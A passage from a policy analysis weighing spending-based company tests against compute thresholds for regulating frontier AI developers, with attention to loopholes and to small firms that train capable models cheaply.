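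A company test covers all of the large laboratory's models without anyone counting operations. The laboratory cannot escape the test by training more efficiently, and it knows roughly what it will spend next year. But a spending test alone would also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software and has never trained a general-purpose model. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this by also requiring a large model, which brings back the compute line and its problems. It would be better to require that the company develop general-purpose models of any size.

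Accountants would also have to decide what counts as AI spending. The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes money spent on "security, or evaluation", so a company slightly below a tier could enter it by spending more on testing its models. Congress could easily leave those costs out.

The main difficulty with a company test is that any size threshold will miss a small firm that trains a frontier model. This may not matter much for now, since few small firms have both $83 million for a training run and the skill to match the best models with it. But if training efficiency triples each year, reaching the same capability would cost about $28 million after one year and $9 million after two, even if chips got no cheaper. A company test therefore needs to be backed by a capability test, and the government would probably have to pay to test small firms' models if it wanted those firms to come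 forward.
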